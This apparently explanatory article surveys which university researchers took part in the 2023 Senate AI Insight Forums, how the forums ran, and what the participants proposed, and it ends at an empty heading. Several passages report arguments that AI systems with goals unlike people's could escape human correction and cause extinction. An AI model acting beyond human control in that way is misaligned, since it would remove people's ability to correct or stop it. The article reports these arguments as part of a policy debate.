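# University researchers in the 2023 Senate AI Insight Forums

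## Why the Senate held closed-door forums on AI in 2023

The AI Insight Forums were nine private meetings on artificial intelligence that Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, and three other senators held between 13 September and 6 December 2023. The senators wanted expert advice before Congress wrote laws on AI. More than 150 people took part by invitation, including company executives, union leaders, civil rights advocates and policy analysts. About one in eight participants was a university researcher. In May 2024, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, the four senators published their recommendations in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (the roadmap).

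Congress had little experience with AI and faced growing pressure to act. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, had brought AI to public attention. In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. By December nearly 34,000 people had signed this pause letter, according to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running account of the forums on the news site Tech Policy Press. The main signatories included the computer scientists Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped to write it. All four later took part in Schumer's forums. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement Eighth AI Insight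 Forum*, Schumer (2023) reminded the participants of the letter before they discussed catastrophic risk.

### The terms of the debate

GPT-4 was the standard example in 2023 of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Much of the worry was about what might come after it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all mental work. Schumer spoke of AGI and "super-intelligent AI" as one thing, although a machine could in principle equal people without far surpassing them. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) gave a reason to expect AGI to lead to super-intelligent AI. Once programmers automate a task such as chess, machines tend to pass the human level quickly and permanently, and Bourgon saw no reason why scientific research or persuasion should be different.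 MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend. This is hard partly because developers do not write a modern system's behavior line by line. They design a learning procedure and run it on a lot of data, which produces a network of up to trillions of numbers. The network gives useful output, but nobody can fully work out why by examining those numbers. Testing can show how the system behaves in the cases somebody thought to try, but it gives much weaker grounds for confidence about other cases.

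Bourgon went on to argue that people could lose control of an AI system, meaning they could no longer correct or stop it. Humans have driven many other species to extinction because human goals happened to conflict with those species' interests and humans were more capable. By the same reasoning, an AI system more capable than people, with goals that differ from theirs, would put people in the weaker position even without malice. MIRI considered human extinction the most likely outcome if developers built such systems before solving alignment. Several participants in the same forum put the chance of catastrophe at zero.

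Another dispute was over who should hold the most capable models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. A company can keep them on its own servers and sell access, or it can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. Meta had released one, Llama 2, in July 2023. *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (Confino, 2023) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that openness helps to level the playing field. But a company cannot take back weights that strangers have already copied. Schumer told VentureBeat that summer that bad people can use open AI, but also that three companies should not dominate the whole field.

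### Schumer's case for a new process

On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before Congress and asked it to regulate AI. Three senators had already offered to help Schumer, a New York Democrat, and the four future hosts of the forums met in his office the day after the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. The three were Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Heinrich and Rounds also led the Senate's AI Caucus, an informal group of members interested in the technology.

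On 21 June, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Schumer presented both a set of priorities and a way of working. The priorities bore the name SAFE Innovation Framework. Innovation came first, as the "north star", and the four letters stood for conditions on it. Schumer, in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, explained them as follows:

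- Security covered the country, against hostile governments and criminals with AI, and also workers, against the loss of their jobs.
- Accountability meant limits on companies that might use AI to track children, exploit people with addictions or bring racial bias into hiring. It also meant credit and payment for writers, artists and inventors.
- Foundations referred to democracy, and above all to elections, which fabricated footage of candidates could disrupt as early as 2024.
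- Explainability meant that a user should be able to find out, in simple terms, why a system gave one answer and not another. Schumer did not want to force companies to reveal their algorithms, and conceded that even experts could not always say why a system answered as it did.

The framework named goals but left the rules undecided, with no licensing scheme and no test that a model would have to pass. None of the four letters in its acronym stands for catastrophe, although the speech mentioned the danger that people might be unable to manage the technology at all, and the topics for the autumn included "guarding against doomsday scenarios".

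Schumer's main argument for a new process was speed. In an ordinary hearing, witnesses read opening statements, and then each senator asks questions for five minutes, often on unrelated points. Schumer said that by the time Congress had learned enough that way, AI would have changed. He said panels of experts who argued with one another could do "years of work in a matter of months". Asked for a timetable after the speech, he promised legislation in months, not years, according to the CSIS (2023) transcript.

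This argument supported learning quickly more than legislating quickly. The forums could not draft or amend bills. Schumer left that work to the committees, and the Senate would have held about a dozen hearings on AI by the end of the week of the first forum. The roadmap gives another, perhaps stronger, reason for the forums. AI affects employment, defense, copyright and elections, among other areas, so no single committee has authority over it, and a forum could bring together people whom the committee system would have kept apart.

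### How a forum worked

A schedule for the first forum, which Axios (2023) obtained, described it and future forums as "a dialogue between experts". Schumer's office chose the guests. The four hosts moderated and asked the questions. They invited all other senators to listen, but at the first forum those senators could not speak or ask questions. The hosts did not admit the press or the public, and no official transcript has appeared.

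| Forum | Date (2023) | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Inaugural forum |
| 2 | 24 October | Supporting U.S. innovation in AI |
| 3 | 1 November | AI and the workforce |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses of AI |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright |
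| 8 | 6 December | Safeguarding against AI risks |
| 9 | 6 December | National security |

These are the roadmap's titles. On the day itself the eighth forum had a more dramatic one, "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios".

The first forum was scheduled for at least six hours, and the second lasted three. Most later sessions were shorter. The fourth, sixth and eighth took about two hours each, usually in two halves. On 6 December, for example, Schumer and Young led an hour on long-term risks, and Rounds and Heinrich led an hour on possible solutions. Schumer (2023) explained in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement Seventh AI Insight Forum* that the seventh ran for three hours because its subjects overlapped so much.

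Seventeen people attended the eighth forum, so two hours allowed about seven minutes each, even if the senators had said nothing. Participants in the fourth told Miller that they felt rushed. One of them, the racial equity consultant Dominique Harrison, had wanted to say more about bias in banking algorithms but never got a second turn. The written statements partly made up for the lack of speaking time. The organizers asked each participant for a paper of up to five pages before the session, and Schumer's office published most of them, so a researcher could still submit a detailed proposal in writing.

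The audience of senators shrank as well. More than 60 came to the first forum. Besides the hosts, Miller lists two senators, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, who attended at least part of the 6 December session on catastrophic risk, and five who attended the session on national security that afternoon. Guests and congressional staff filled the room, and staff do much of the work on a bill, but few senators heard the researchers speak about doomsday scenarios.

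On 30 October, two days before the third and fourth forums, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use" of AI. An executive order instructs federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress, but a later president can withdraw it, so senators still had to decide what belonged in law. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, had feared that the order would take over the discussion on 1 November. She told Miller that it did not, because most of the order was still very general and people at the table were being more concrete. Weeks later, in a written statement for the ninth forum, the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, objected to the order's exemptions for national security systems.

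### The dispute over closed doors

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat in Schumer's leadership team, attacked the closed-door format before the first forum began. If technology billionaires wanted to lobby Congress, Warren said in the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023), they could do it in public. The Senate could already question them at hearings, where witnesses sometimes testify under oath. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, agreed and did not attend. He told Raw Story that the executives should have testified under oath, or at least in public. Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023) reported that Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, called the meeting helpful but did not understand why it was closed. Some journalists asked how anyone could hold participants to account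 for what they said in private, and others dismissed the event as scripted theater.

The hosts' main reply was that privacy makes people franker. MeriTalk reported that Rounds told an audience the day before that some guests might be "a little bit more candid" behind closed doors. Afterwards Schumer said, in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight*, that the participants had talked to each other "unvarnished". Young asked the critics to name the experts they thought were missing. Not every opponent of the large technology companies shared Warren's view. Bernie Sanders saw nothing wrong with an exchange of ideas, and Ted Cruz found the objection odd.

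Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who took part in the second forum, told VentureBeat beforehand that people speak more directly behind closed doors because they don't have to stick to public talking points, but that nobody can hold them to what they say.

Closing the doors may not have gained the Senate much candor, though this is hard to judge. IBM gave reporters a preview of what its chief executive would say at the first forum, and Axios (2023) obtained a copy of Zuckerberg's prepared remarks. Many participants in later sessions described the discussion to journalists soon after it ended. The secrecy therefore mainly hid the exchanges between participants rather than their positions, and Schumer had said those exchanges would make the forums better than hearings.

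The need for candor also doesn't address Warren's other complaint, that senators could not ask questions from the floor, since a private meeting can still allow them. Rounds defended the other senators' silence as a way to get as much information as possible from the guests while the senators were still paying attention. After the first forum, Schumer told reporters that later ones could be open to the public, but all nine were closed.

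### The surviving record

The main source for what the researchers argued is their written statements. The roadmap's appendix links to them, and only three of the 143 seats at the second through ninth forums have no statement. One of the three was held by a university researcher, the economist Tyler Cowen of George Mason University. Because participants wrote the statements before the meetings, they are good evidence of what each participant wanted the Senate to do, but poor evidence of what that person said aloud or how anyone answered.

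Schumer's office also released opening and closing remarks. Some, including *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate’s Second AI Insight Forum*, are texts "as prepared for delivery", so they may differ from what people in the room heard. The roadmap adds a short summary of each forum, written by the hosts, who tend to stress agreement.

Interviews, most of them in Miller's tracker, are almost the only source on the discussion itself. They are valuable but impossible to check. For instance, several people told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, got a notable share of the time at the fourth forum, but nobody can measure that share without a transcript. The attendance lists also differ slightly. For the sixth forum, Miller lists Linda Lipsen as the representative of the American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, while the roadmap lists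 Sean Domnick.

The 13 September forum drew the most attention but has the thinnest record. The appendix links no written statements for it, so the remaining sources are Schumer's speeches, the remarks that companies gave to reporters, and whatever participants and senators chose to say as they left or in the days after.

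## Which university researchers were invited

Of the 169 people who took part in the nine forums, 21 (12 percent) were university researchers, and each of them attended once. The count comes from the appendix to the roadmap, where the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group listed every participant's name and title. The appendix has 174 entries because five people attended two forums each: Alex Karp of the software company Palantir, Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association, Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO union federation, and Eric Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank.

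A participant counts as a university researcher if the appendix lists them with a current or former post, of any rank, at a university or university research center. A professor listed only under a company or nonprofit does not count.

| Forum | Participants | University researchers | Names and fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inaugural | 31 | 1 | Deborah Raji, UC Berkeley (auditing of AI systems) |
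| 2. Innovation | 21 | 5 | Jodi Forlizzi, Carnegie Mellon (computer science); Kofi Nyarko, Morgan State (electrical and computer engineering); Suresh Venkatasubramanian, Brown (computer science); Tyler Cowen, George Mason (economics); Rafael Reif, MIT (former president) |
| 3. Workforce | 15 | 3 | Daron Acemoglu, MIT (economics); Anton Korinek, Virginia (economics); José-Marie Griffiths, Dakota State (president) |
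| 4. High-impact uses | 16 | 3 | Arvind Narayanan, Princeton (computer science); Julia Stoyanovich, New York University (computer science); Surya Mattu, Princeton (digital investigations) |
| 5. Elections | 18 | 1 | Alex Stamos, Stanford (internet abuse) |
| 6. Privacy and liability | 16 | 1 | Ganesh Sitaraman, Vanderbilt (law) |
| 7. Transparency and copyright | 19 | 1 | Cynthia Rudin, Duke (computer science) |
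| 8. AI risks | 17 | 5 | Yoshua Bengio, Montreal (computer science); Stuart Russell, UC Berkeley (computer science); Renée Cummings, Virginia (data science); Alexander Titus, Southern California (information science); Huey-Meei Chang, Georgetown (Chinese science and technology) |
| 9. National security | 21 | 1 | Anna Puglisi, Georgetown (security and emerging technology) |
| Total | 174 | 21 | |

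The forums on innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses and AI risks had 16 of the 21 researchers between them. The other five forums had one each, including Stamos on elections and Puglisi on national security.

Eleven of the researchers worked in computing, engineering or data science. Three were economists. Sitaraman was the only law professor, although liability, copyright and civil rights came up in several forums. Griffiths ran a university and Reif had run one. The other four (Mattu, Stamos, Chang and Puglisi) worked at research or policy centers. No title in the appendix mentions political science, philosophy or medicine.

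The 21 researchers came from 16 universities, of which only Bengio's was outside the United States. Most were large research universities. One exception was Morgan State in Baltimore. In *AI Insight Forum Remarks*, Morgan State's Nyarko told the senators that he also spoke for other historically Black colleges and universities.

Of these researchers, only Russell and Bengio clearly worked on alignment. Both attended the eighth forum, which had "alignment" in its original title. Rudin designs models that people can understand, which could help with alignment, but her main concern was decisions in fields such as medicine and criminal justice. Several of the other computer scientists studied bias, auditing or whether AI products work. Most of the specialists in advanced AI safety at the eighth forum came from MIRI, Anthropic and OpenAI rather than universities.

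### Borderline cases

Many AI experts work for a university and another organization at the same time. The appendix lists Raji as both a Berkeley researcher and a fellow at Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* called her an academic expert but gave Mozilla as her only affiliation. If the appendix had done the same, it would show no university researchers at the first forum. Korinek signed *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future* (2023) as both a University of Virginia professor and economics lead at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization.

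Max Tegmark and Zachary Lipton have the strongest case for inclusion among the people left out of the count. The appendix lists Tegmark only as president of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the pause letter, but Tegmark (2023) also signed *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* as a professor of physics at MIT. The appendix lists Lipton only as chief scientific officer of Abridge, a company whose AI drafts medical notes from recorded doctor-patient conversations. Lipton (2023) gave both that post and an assistant professorship at Carnegie Mellon in *Focusing the AI Policy Conversation*, which he wrote in a personal capacity.

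Aleksander Mądry has a weaker claim to be counted as a university researcher. A few months after the forums, Princeton University's *Princeton AI Alignment and Safety Seminar (PASS)* described him as an MIT professor on leave. However, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023) does not mention MIT and mostly describes OpenAI's safety program. Counting him as a university researcher would misrepresent whose views he presented. Andrew Ng's case is similar. He also teaches at Stanford, but the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* and the appendix give only his post at AI Fund, an investment firm.

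Whether Alondra Nelson and Ben Ginsberg count as university researchers depends on what counts as a university. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* identifies Nelson as a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, which employs scholars to do research but does not belong to a university. Ginsberg, an election lawyer, was a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford, but the appendix does not mention Stanford.

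A looser rule could add three people to the count. In *AI for the People Remarks on AI Liability*, Nkonde listed a policy fellowship at the Oxford Internet Institute, part of the University of Oxford, before the nonprofit that appears in the appendix. The Brennan Center for Justice sent Lawrence Norden to the fifth forum and Faiza Patel to the ninth. Norden's title in the appendix places the center "at New York University", though Patel's does not, so on a literal reading Norden should be counted. The total of 21 excludes him because the center operates as an independent policy group and Miller treats it as civil society.

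| Who counts | Researchers | Share of 169 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Professors only | 13 | 8% |
| Anyone with a university post in the appendix | 21 | 12% |
| Those 21, plus Tegmark, Nelson, Lipton, Mądry, Ng and Ginsberg | 27 | 16% |
| Those 27, plus Nkonde, Norden and Patel | 30 | 18% |

Searching every participant's biography would probably turn up more part-time academic posts. The choice of rule matters most for the eighth forum, where counting Mądry and Ng would raise the number of university researchers from five to seven out of 17. Both would then appear on the university side of the debate about catastrophic risk, although one spoke for a company and the other for an investment firm.

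### The Tech Policy Press tally

Miller separately counted 108 attendees at the first six forums in the Tech Policy Press tracker: 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society, 14 from academia and a few others, including two state officials. Civil society included think tanks, labor unions and advocacy groups. The appendix also gives 14 university researchers for those six forums, but out of 117 participants.

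The nine extra people all belong to the first forum. VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed door* named 22 participants in advance, and Miller uses the same number, while the appendix lists 31. All nine came from organizations already represented on the list of 22. Nick Clegg, for example, came from Meta, as did Mark Zuckerberg, who was on that list. Seddiq reported in *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* that at least a few executives would leave after lunch and send in their deputies, so the appendix probably counts both. Without the nine, university researchers would make up 13 percent of all participants instead of 12.

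Both counts are 14, but they may not include the same people. Miller calls Nelson a professor and gives Lipton's post at Carnegie Mellon, but groups Lipton with industry when describing the discussion. The lists also differ on who represented the Service Employees International Union at the fourth forum, with Janelle Jones in Miller's list and Alvin Velazquez in the appendix.

Some titles also differ between the two lists. Sitaraman has a named chair at Vanderbilt in Miller's list but is an assistant professor in the appendix. Stamos is director of the Stanford Internet Observatory in Miller's list and its former director in the appendix, probably because the Working Group updated some titles before it published the roadmap in May 2024. This is a good reason to count Stamos's former post. The case for counting Reif's is weaker because he had already left the MIT presidency when he attended.

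### How the hosts chose participants

Schumer's office ran the invitations, but the other hosts took part. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, thanked the three senators and their staffs for helping to organize the sixth forum. The roadmap describes whom they wanted in each session:

- companies that develop, deploy or use AI, from startups to established firms
- suppliers of the hardware and software that AI depends on
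- "academia and civil society", a single group that included AI researchers

University researchers had no category of their own. They shared one with think tanks, unions and advocacy groups, which also wanted seats. However, Schumer named research separately, alongside business, civil rights, defense, labor and the arts, in a speech before the first forum (*Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate’s First AI Insight Forum*).

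These categories don't explain why the hosts chose one computer scientist over another. The best evidence on an individual choice concerns Griffiths, whose university is in South Dakota, the state Rounds represents. In July 2023 Rounds invited her to moderate an AI briefing for all senators and praised both her and the university as national leaders, according to Dakota State University's *DSU President Moderates AI Briefing for All Senators* (2023). She joined the workforce forum in November, according to the university's *From the Great Plains to Washington, D.C* (2024), which also includes his earlier praise. It seems likely that Rounds suggested her for the forum too, though neither announcement mentions this.

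Other researchers had already worked on AI policy or taken a public position on it. Venkatasubramanian and Nelson had helped write the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of nonbinding principles from 2022. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark had backed the pause letter. The hosts may have looked for people with a public profile, but this is only an inference from the list.

Outsiders had little chance to influence who was invited. Schumer's office gave Axios the guest list for the second forum 11 days before the meeting (Axios, *Exclusive details on Schumer's next AI forum*, 2023), but the office had already chosen the guests.

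### Complaints about balance

Schumer promised before the first forum that the series would be "above all, balanced", Seddiq reported. At the third forum, he called a balanced range of views a top priority (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*). Critics thought the first forum had already broken the promise. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* counted 13 technology chief executives among the 22 participants. That count is somewhat too high, since VentureBeat's list has nine serving chief executives of technology companies, two former ones (Bill Gates and Schmidt) and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. These 12 were still a majority, and Raji was the only participant with a university post.

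Raji herself complained on X about the lack of researchers and academics. Venkatasubramanian told the Daily Beast that the first forum would set the tone, and that its guest list showed whose voices Congress took more seriously. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called it a myth that only the people who build AI understand it well enough to inform regulation. A prominent AI researcher, who did not want to be named, told Seddiq that it was hard to have a serious debate in a closed meeting weighted toward corporations. Clément Delangue, chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face and one of the industry guests, also wrote that the list might not be the most representative.

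Artists, as well as researchers, had a grievance. After the second forum, the director and actress Justine Bateman pointed out that only one of the first 43 guests was an artist.

Rounds defended the list to the Washington Examiner, saying the guests competed with one another and had different points of view. They did disagree, for instance about open models. But rival companies can still share an interest in how strictly Congress regulates them, so competition between them doesn't replace independent advice.

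Stoyanovich told Miller after the fourth forum that she was unhappy that the first, "perhaps the most visible", had not been balanced, but glad that later ones had more diverse voices. The seat counts up to that point support her view. University researchers held 11 of the 52 seats at the second, third and fourth forums, about one in five, but only three of the 53 seats at the next three.

Miller thought the ninth forum was perhaps the least balanced of all, because it included only two civil society groups and one union among many technology and defense interests. The first and ninth forums each had one university researcher, out of 22 and 21 invited guests respectively. The first had more people from unions and civil rights groups. It also had by far the largest audience of senators, while very few senators heard the five university researchers at the eighth forum.

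## September and October 2023: the opening forum and the forum on innovation

Deborah Raji was the only university researcher at the 13 September forum. She studies how outsiders can audit an AI system, testing whether it works and whom it harms, so that the public does not have to rely on the company that built it. There is no record of what she told the senators, but she took two public positions that autumn.

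In October Raji wrote an article for The Atlantic, *AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future*, siding with those who wanted attention on systems already in use. Gill, who runs the advocacy group Accountable Tech, cited it in a campaign email before the second forum. At the end of the month Raji signed a Mozilla statement on safety and openness. The signatories called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight, proprietary control of AI models could protect society. According to Miller, more than 1,700 other people signed, including Alondra Nelson, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and employees of Meta.

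### The show of hands

Schumer asked everyone at the first forum whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. Axios' *Schumer previews the next AI forum* (2023) likewise reported that companies, labor groups and advocates agreed on the need for regulation but not on how to regulate. Some participants wanted Congress to create a new agency for AI, while others preferred to use existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards.

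The executives risked little by raising their hands, since the question did not mention a specific rule. Few of them would have wanted to be the only person objecting in front of so many senators. In a Fortune column published six days later, *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to ‘stifle innovation’*, Lazzaro (2023) was suspicious of the industry's motives for warning about the dangers of regulation.

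The agreement also became vaguer as Schumer retold it. He opened the second forum by reminding participants that everyone at the first had supported a government role in regulating AI. In his closing remarks, he said the agreement covered support for American innovation as well as guardrails. The next day, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*, he told the Senate that everybody agreed government "has to be involved". An investor who wanted research grants and no new rules could have agreed with that last statement.

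Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown, still found the show of hands useful. He told Miller that it set a baseline, so that participants in the second forum could discuss what to regulate and how.

### What the researchers asked for in October

At the forum on innovation on 24 October, the five university researchers and the borderline cases Nelson and Max Tegmark met investors and company founders. The investors included Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz and John Doerr of Kleiner Perkins, and the founders included Patrick Collison of the payments firm Stripe.

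Schumer had split the subject into "transformational" innovation, such as new cures, and "sustainable" innovation, which reduces harms such as job loss and bias. Nelson told Miller she was not convinced by the division. She said all innovation needed to be transformational because "the status quo is not sustainable".

Venkatasubramanian (2023), in *The AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, argued that work on fairness had already produced useful technology. To detect discrimination by algorithms, researchers developed tests that can show whether a system performs equally well for different groups. Researchers can also use a biased algorithm to trace bias in the human decisions it learned from. Methods for explaining an AI system's predictions have helped scientists find patterns in cosmology and chemistry.

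Venkatasubramanian said companies may not adopt this work without a law, even if it is useful, because they fear falling behind in the short term to competitors that don't. Executives and engineers had told him repeatedly that they were waiting to see what rules Washington would make. This evidence comes from private conversations, and executives have reasons to blame uncertainty for their own inaction, but it explains why a common rule might help companies that want to be careful.

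He mainly asked for a law requiring companies to show their work to an independent authority. Systems would have to be safe, effective, explainable and free of discrimination, and use as little personal data as possible. He rejected the objection that this would expose trade secrets, since makers of cars, planes and drugs already have to demonstrate safety and do so without losing theirs. He also asked Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the National AI Research Resource to give researchers shared computing power and data.

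Jodi Forlizzi, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon, was more interested in how organizations design and introduce AI. In *Statement to the US Senate* (2023), she reported that nearly 85 percent of AI innovations within companies fail before deployment, and nearly 40 percent of the rest fail afterwards. Those figures would mean that only about 9 percent succeed. However, she cites a New York Times article about layoffs at Amazon for them, so they need better support.

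Forlizzi's own research with the hotel workers' union UNITE HERE gives a more convincing example. Some hotels use software to tell housekeepers which room to clean next. Housekeepers used to choose an order that was easier on their bodies. The software may send them back and forth along corridors and between floors with carts weighing 200 to 300 pounds. It may also assign several checkout rooms in a row instead of alternating them with rooms that need less cleaning. Workers repeatedly told Forlizzi's team that the software wasted their time.

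Forlizzi made four recommendations:

- Companies should involve workers in designing, developing and introducing AI.
- The federal government should fund research on how to do this, and on which lessons carry over from one workplace to another. In an earlier study, workers in two hospital wings with identical layouts had very different views of the same robot, because one wing treated cancer patients and the other cared for women after childbirth.
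- Product teams should look for risks while they are still choosing a problem to solve, before they have built anything.
- Government should fund training in digital skills, especially for older workers.

Nyarko, the Morgan State engineer, asked Congress to require transparency in algorithms, set strict standards for data protection and give people more control over their data. He wanted money for AI teaching and research centers at historically Black colleges and universities. He also wanted research on verifying and controlling AI systems so that they "align with human values and behave as intended". His requests covered both discrimination and loss of control, concerns that often appeared to belong to rival camps in 2023. He urged Congress to prioritize advice from universities and other independent experts over advice from industry and lobbyists.

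Rafael Reif, the former president of MIT, wanted more federal money for university research, above all for computing. In *AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, Reif (2023) wrote that even top universities could not supply enough computer time, which was one reason faculty and students left for companies. He thought universities were more likely than companies to study why AI systems are so hard to understand, and to try approaches that might not pay off soon. For instance, MIT researchers were studying how children learn, because a toddler can recognize a cat without seeing a thousand pictures of one.

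Reif, a former university president with an obvious interest in university funding, did not treat regulation as a threat to research. He compared AI with cars, where rules on pollution and safety led companies and universities to do more research on both. He wrote that Congress should start by making sure that existing regulations cover AI, and should leave most of the details to agencies. He also wanted humans to take part in all decisions, civilian and military.

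There is no statement from the economist Tyler Cowen, but a Bloomberg Opinion column he wrote is one guide to his views. He warned that licensing systems tend to turn into "bureaucratic or political squabbling". He also argued that AI has many uses that are hard to predict and that users may be to blame for some of the harms. The column is not a record of what he told the senators, but it suggests that at least one of the five university researchers was closer to the investors on licensing.

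In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, Nelson (2023) described seven points of growing agreement. AI systems should be safe and effective, protect privacy, notify people when they are in use, let people opt out, and not discriminate. They should also serve national security, and the United States should set international standards for them. The first five points closely follow the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which Nelson had helped write, so the list was a program as well as a description of others' views. She acknowledged that people might disagree on particular policies. Her proposals included laws on data use, money for auditing methods, a ban on algorithmic discrimination, and a legal duty of care requiring companies to take reasonable steps to avoid harm.

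"So now is not the time to pause," Nelson wrote, in a session that included one of the authors of the pause letter.

### Tegmark's case for licensing

In *AI Insight Forum*, Tegmark (2023) responded to critics of the letter by saying it had never asked for a pause on all AI development. He divided AI into systems for a specific task, controllable general-purpose systems, and uncontrollable systems that far exceed people at almost all mental work. He argued that the controllable kinds could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had thought of, so society did not need to accept the danger of uncontrollable ones. He attributed this claim to unnamed experts and cited no study.

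His five recommendations were the most demanding proposals for regulation among the researchers' October statements:

1. Developers of highly capable general-purpose systems, and of narrower systems for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, would need an independent audit and a license before deployment. They would have to prove that the system was suitable. Auditors would examine safety and security plans before training, and then assess risk, reliability and ethics before release. They would also consider the danger of publishing the model's weights, which a license could restrict. Monitoring would continue throughout the system's life. Regulators would not license the development of uncontrollable AI at all until they were certain that adequate safeguards existed.
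2. Developers of advanced AI would have to meet strict cybersecurity standards. To help enforce them, anyone who bought or rented large amounts of computing hardware, or carried out a large training run, would have to register with the federal government.
3. A central federal authority would monitor, evaluate and regulate general-purpose AI, advise other agencies and help coordinate the response to an emergency. Existing agencies could continue to handle narrow AI in areas such as finance and health care, with minor changes to their rules where necessary.
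4. Developers of advanced general-purpose systems would be liable for the harm those systems cause. Congress would clarify that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover text or images that an AI system generates, even in response to a user's prompt.
5. The federal government would spend more on technical safety research, on reliable ways to measure the risks of advanced AI, and on countermeasures against misuse and unforeseen behavior.

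The weakest part of the plan is its treatment of uncontrollable AI. Tegmark defined these systems as ones that people cannot understand or effectively control, but a regulator would have to recognize them before anyone had built them. He did not specify how much computing power would require registration, or how to determine when a general-purpose system counts as highly capable. He also acknowledged that researchers could not yet reliably understand or predict the most advanced systems of the time, so a strict regulator might have refused to license any frontier model. Tegmark accepted that outcome for uncontrollable AI on the grounds that developers should not deploy a system they could not prove was suitable, though an opponent would call this a ban.

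Tegmark also disagreed with some of the other researchers about open models. He called publishing a model's weights irreversible. Venkatasubramanian argued that the best way to make systems safe was to open them to everyone for testing, and mentioned a public exercise that summer at DEF CON, a hacker convention, where visitors tried to make AI models misbehave. These positions are partly compatible, because a company can let outsiders test a model on its own servers without giving them the weights. But the company would still control access, and the signatories of the Mozilla statement did not want to rely on that.

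### Where the investors disagreed

Doerr (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, supported "appropriate safeguards" for AI without proposing any in detail. He was far more specific about the rules he wanted Congress to avoid. He wrote that recent antitrust proposals were making it harder for large companies to buy startups. Buyers acquired 836 startups in 2019, while only 82 went public. Venture capital firms make much of their money when startups are sold, so Doerr was defending his own industry as well as innovation.

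Andreessen went much further in a manifesto he had published a week before the forum, which, in Miller's description, appeared to equate regulating AI with murder. He reasoned that AI will save lives, so anyone who slows it down is responsible for deaths it could have prevented. That argument holds only if regulation delays the life-saving uses and the uses it prevents would not have killed anyone.

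The researchers challenged the assumption about delay with examples from other industries. Nelson noted that the Clean Air Act encouraged manufacturers to make and use catalytic converters, which reduce pollution from cars. Tegmark cited the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He said that poor oversight led to the accident and that the public reaction then stopped the authorization of new nuclear plants in the United States for more than 30 years. By this account, weak regulation can harm an industry more than strong regulation. These examples show that rules do not have to stifle innovation. They are less useful for deciding which rules AI needs, because nobody could measure the dangers of a general-purpose AI system as well as regulators could measure exhaust fumes.

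Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, told Miller that the tension over regulation was "very visible in the room" but did not seem insurmountable. Venkatasubramanian noticed that many business participants wanted "rules of the road". Cowen's column also suggests that the division was not simply between universities and business.

Views on China varied too. Doerr warned that the US lead over China in the number of venture capital deals had shrunk from 2:1 in 2022 to 1.3:1 in the first half of 2023. Reif called American leadership essential. Nyarko told senators to be wary of "simplistic calls" to win a race. Tegmark thought a country could win the race to uncontrollable AI and still lose its security, or even help end the human species.

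### The origin of the $32 billion target

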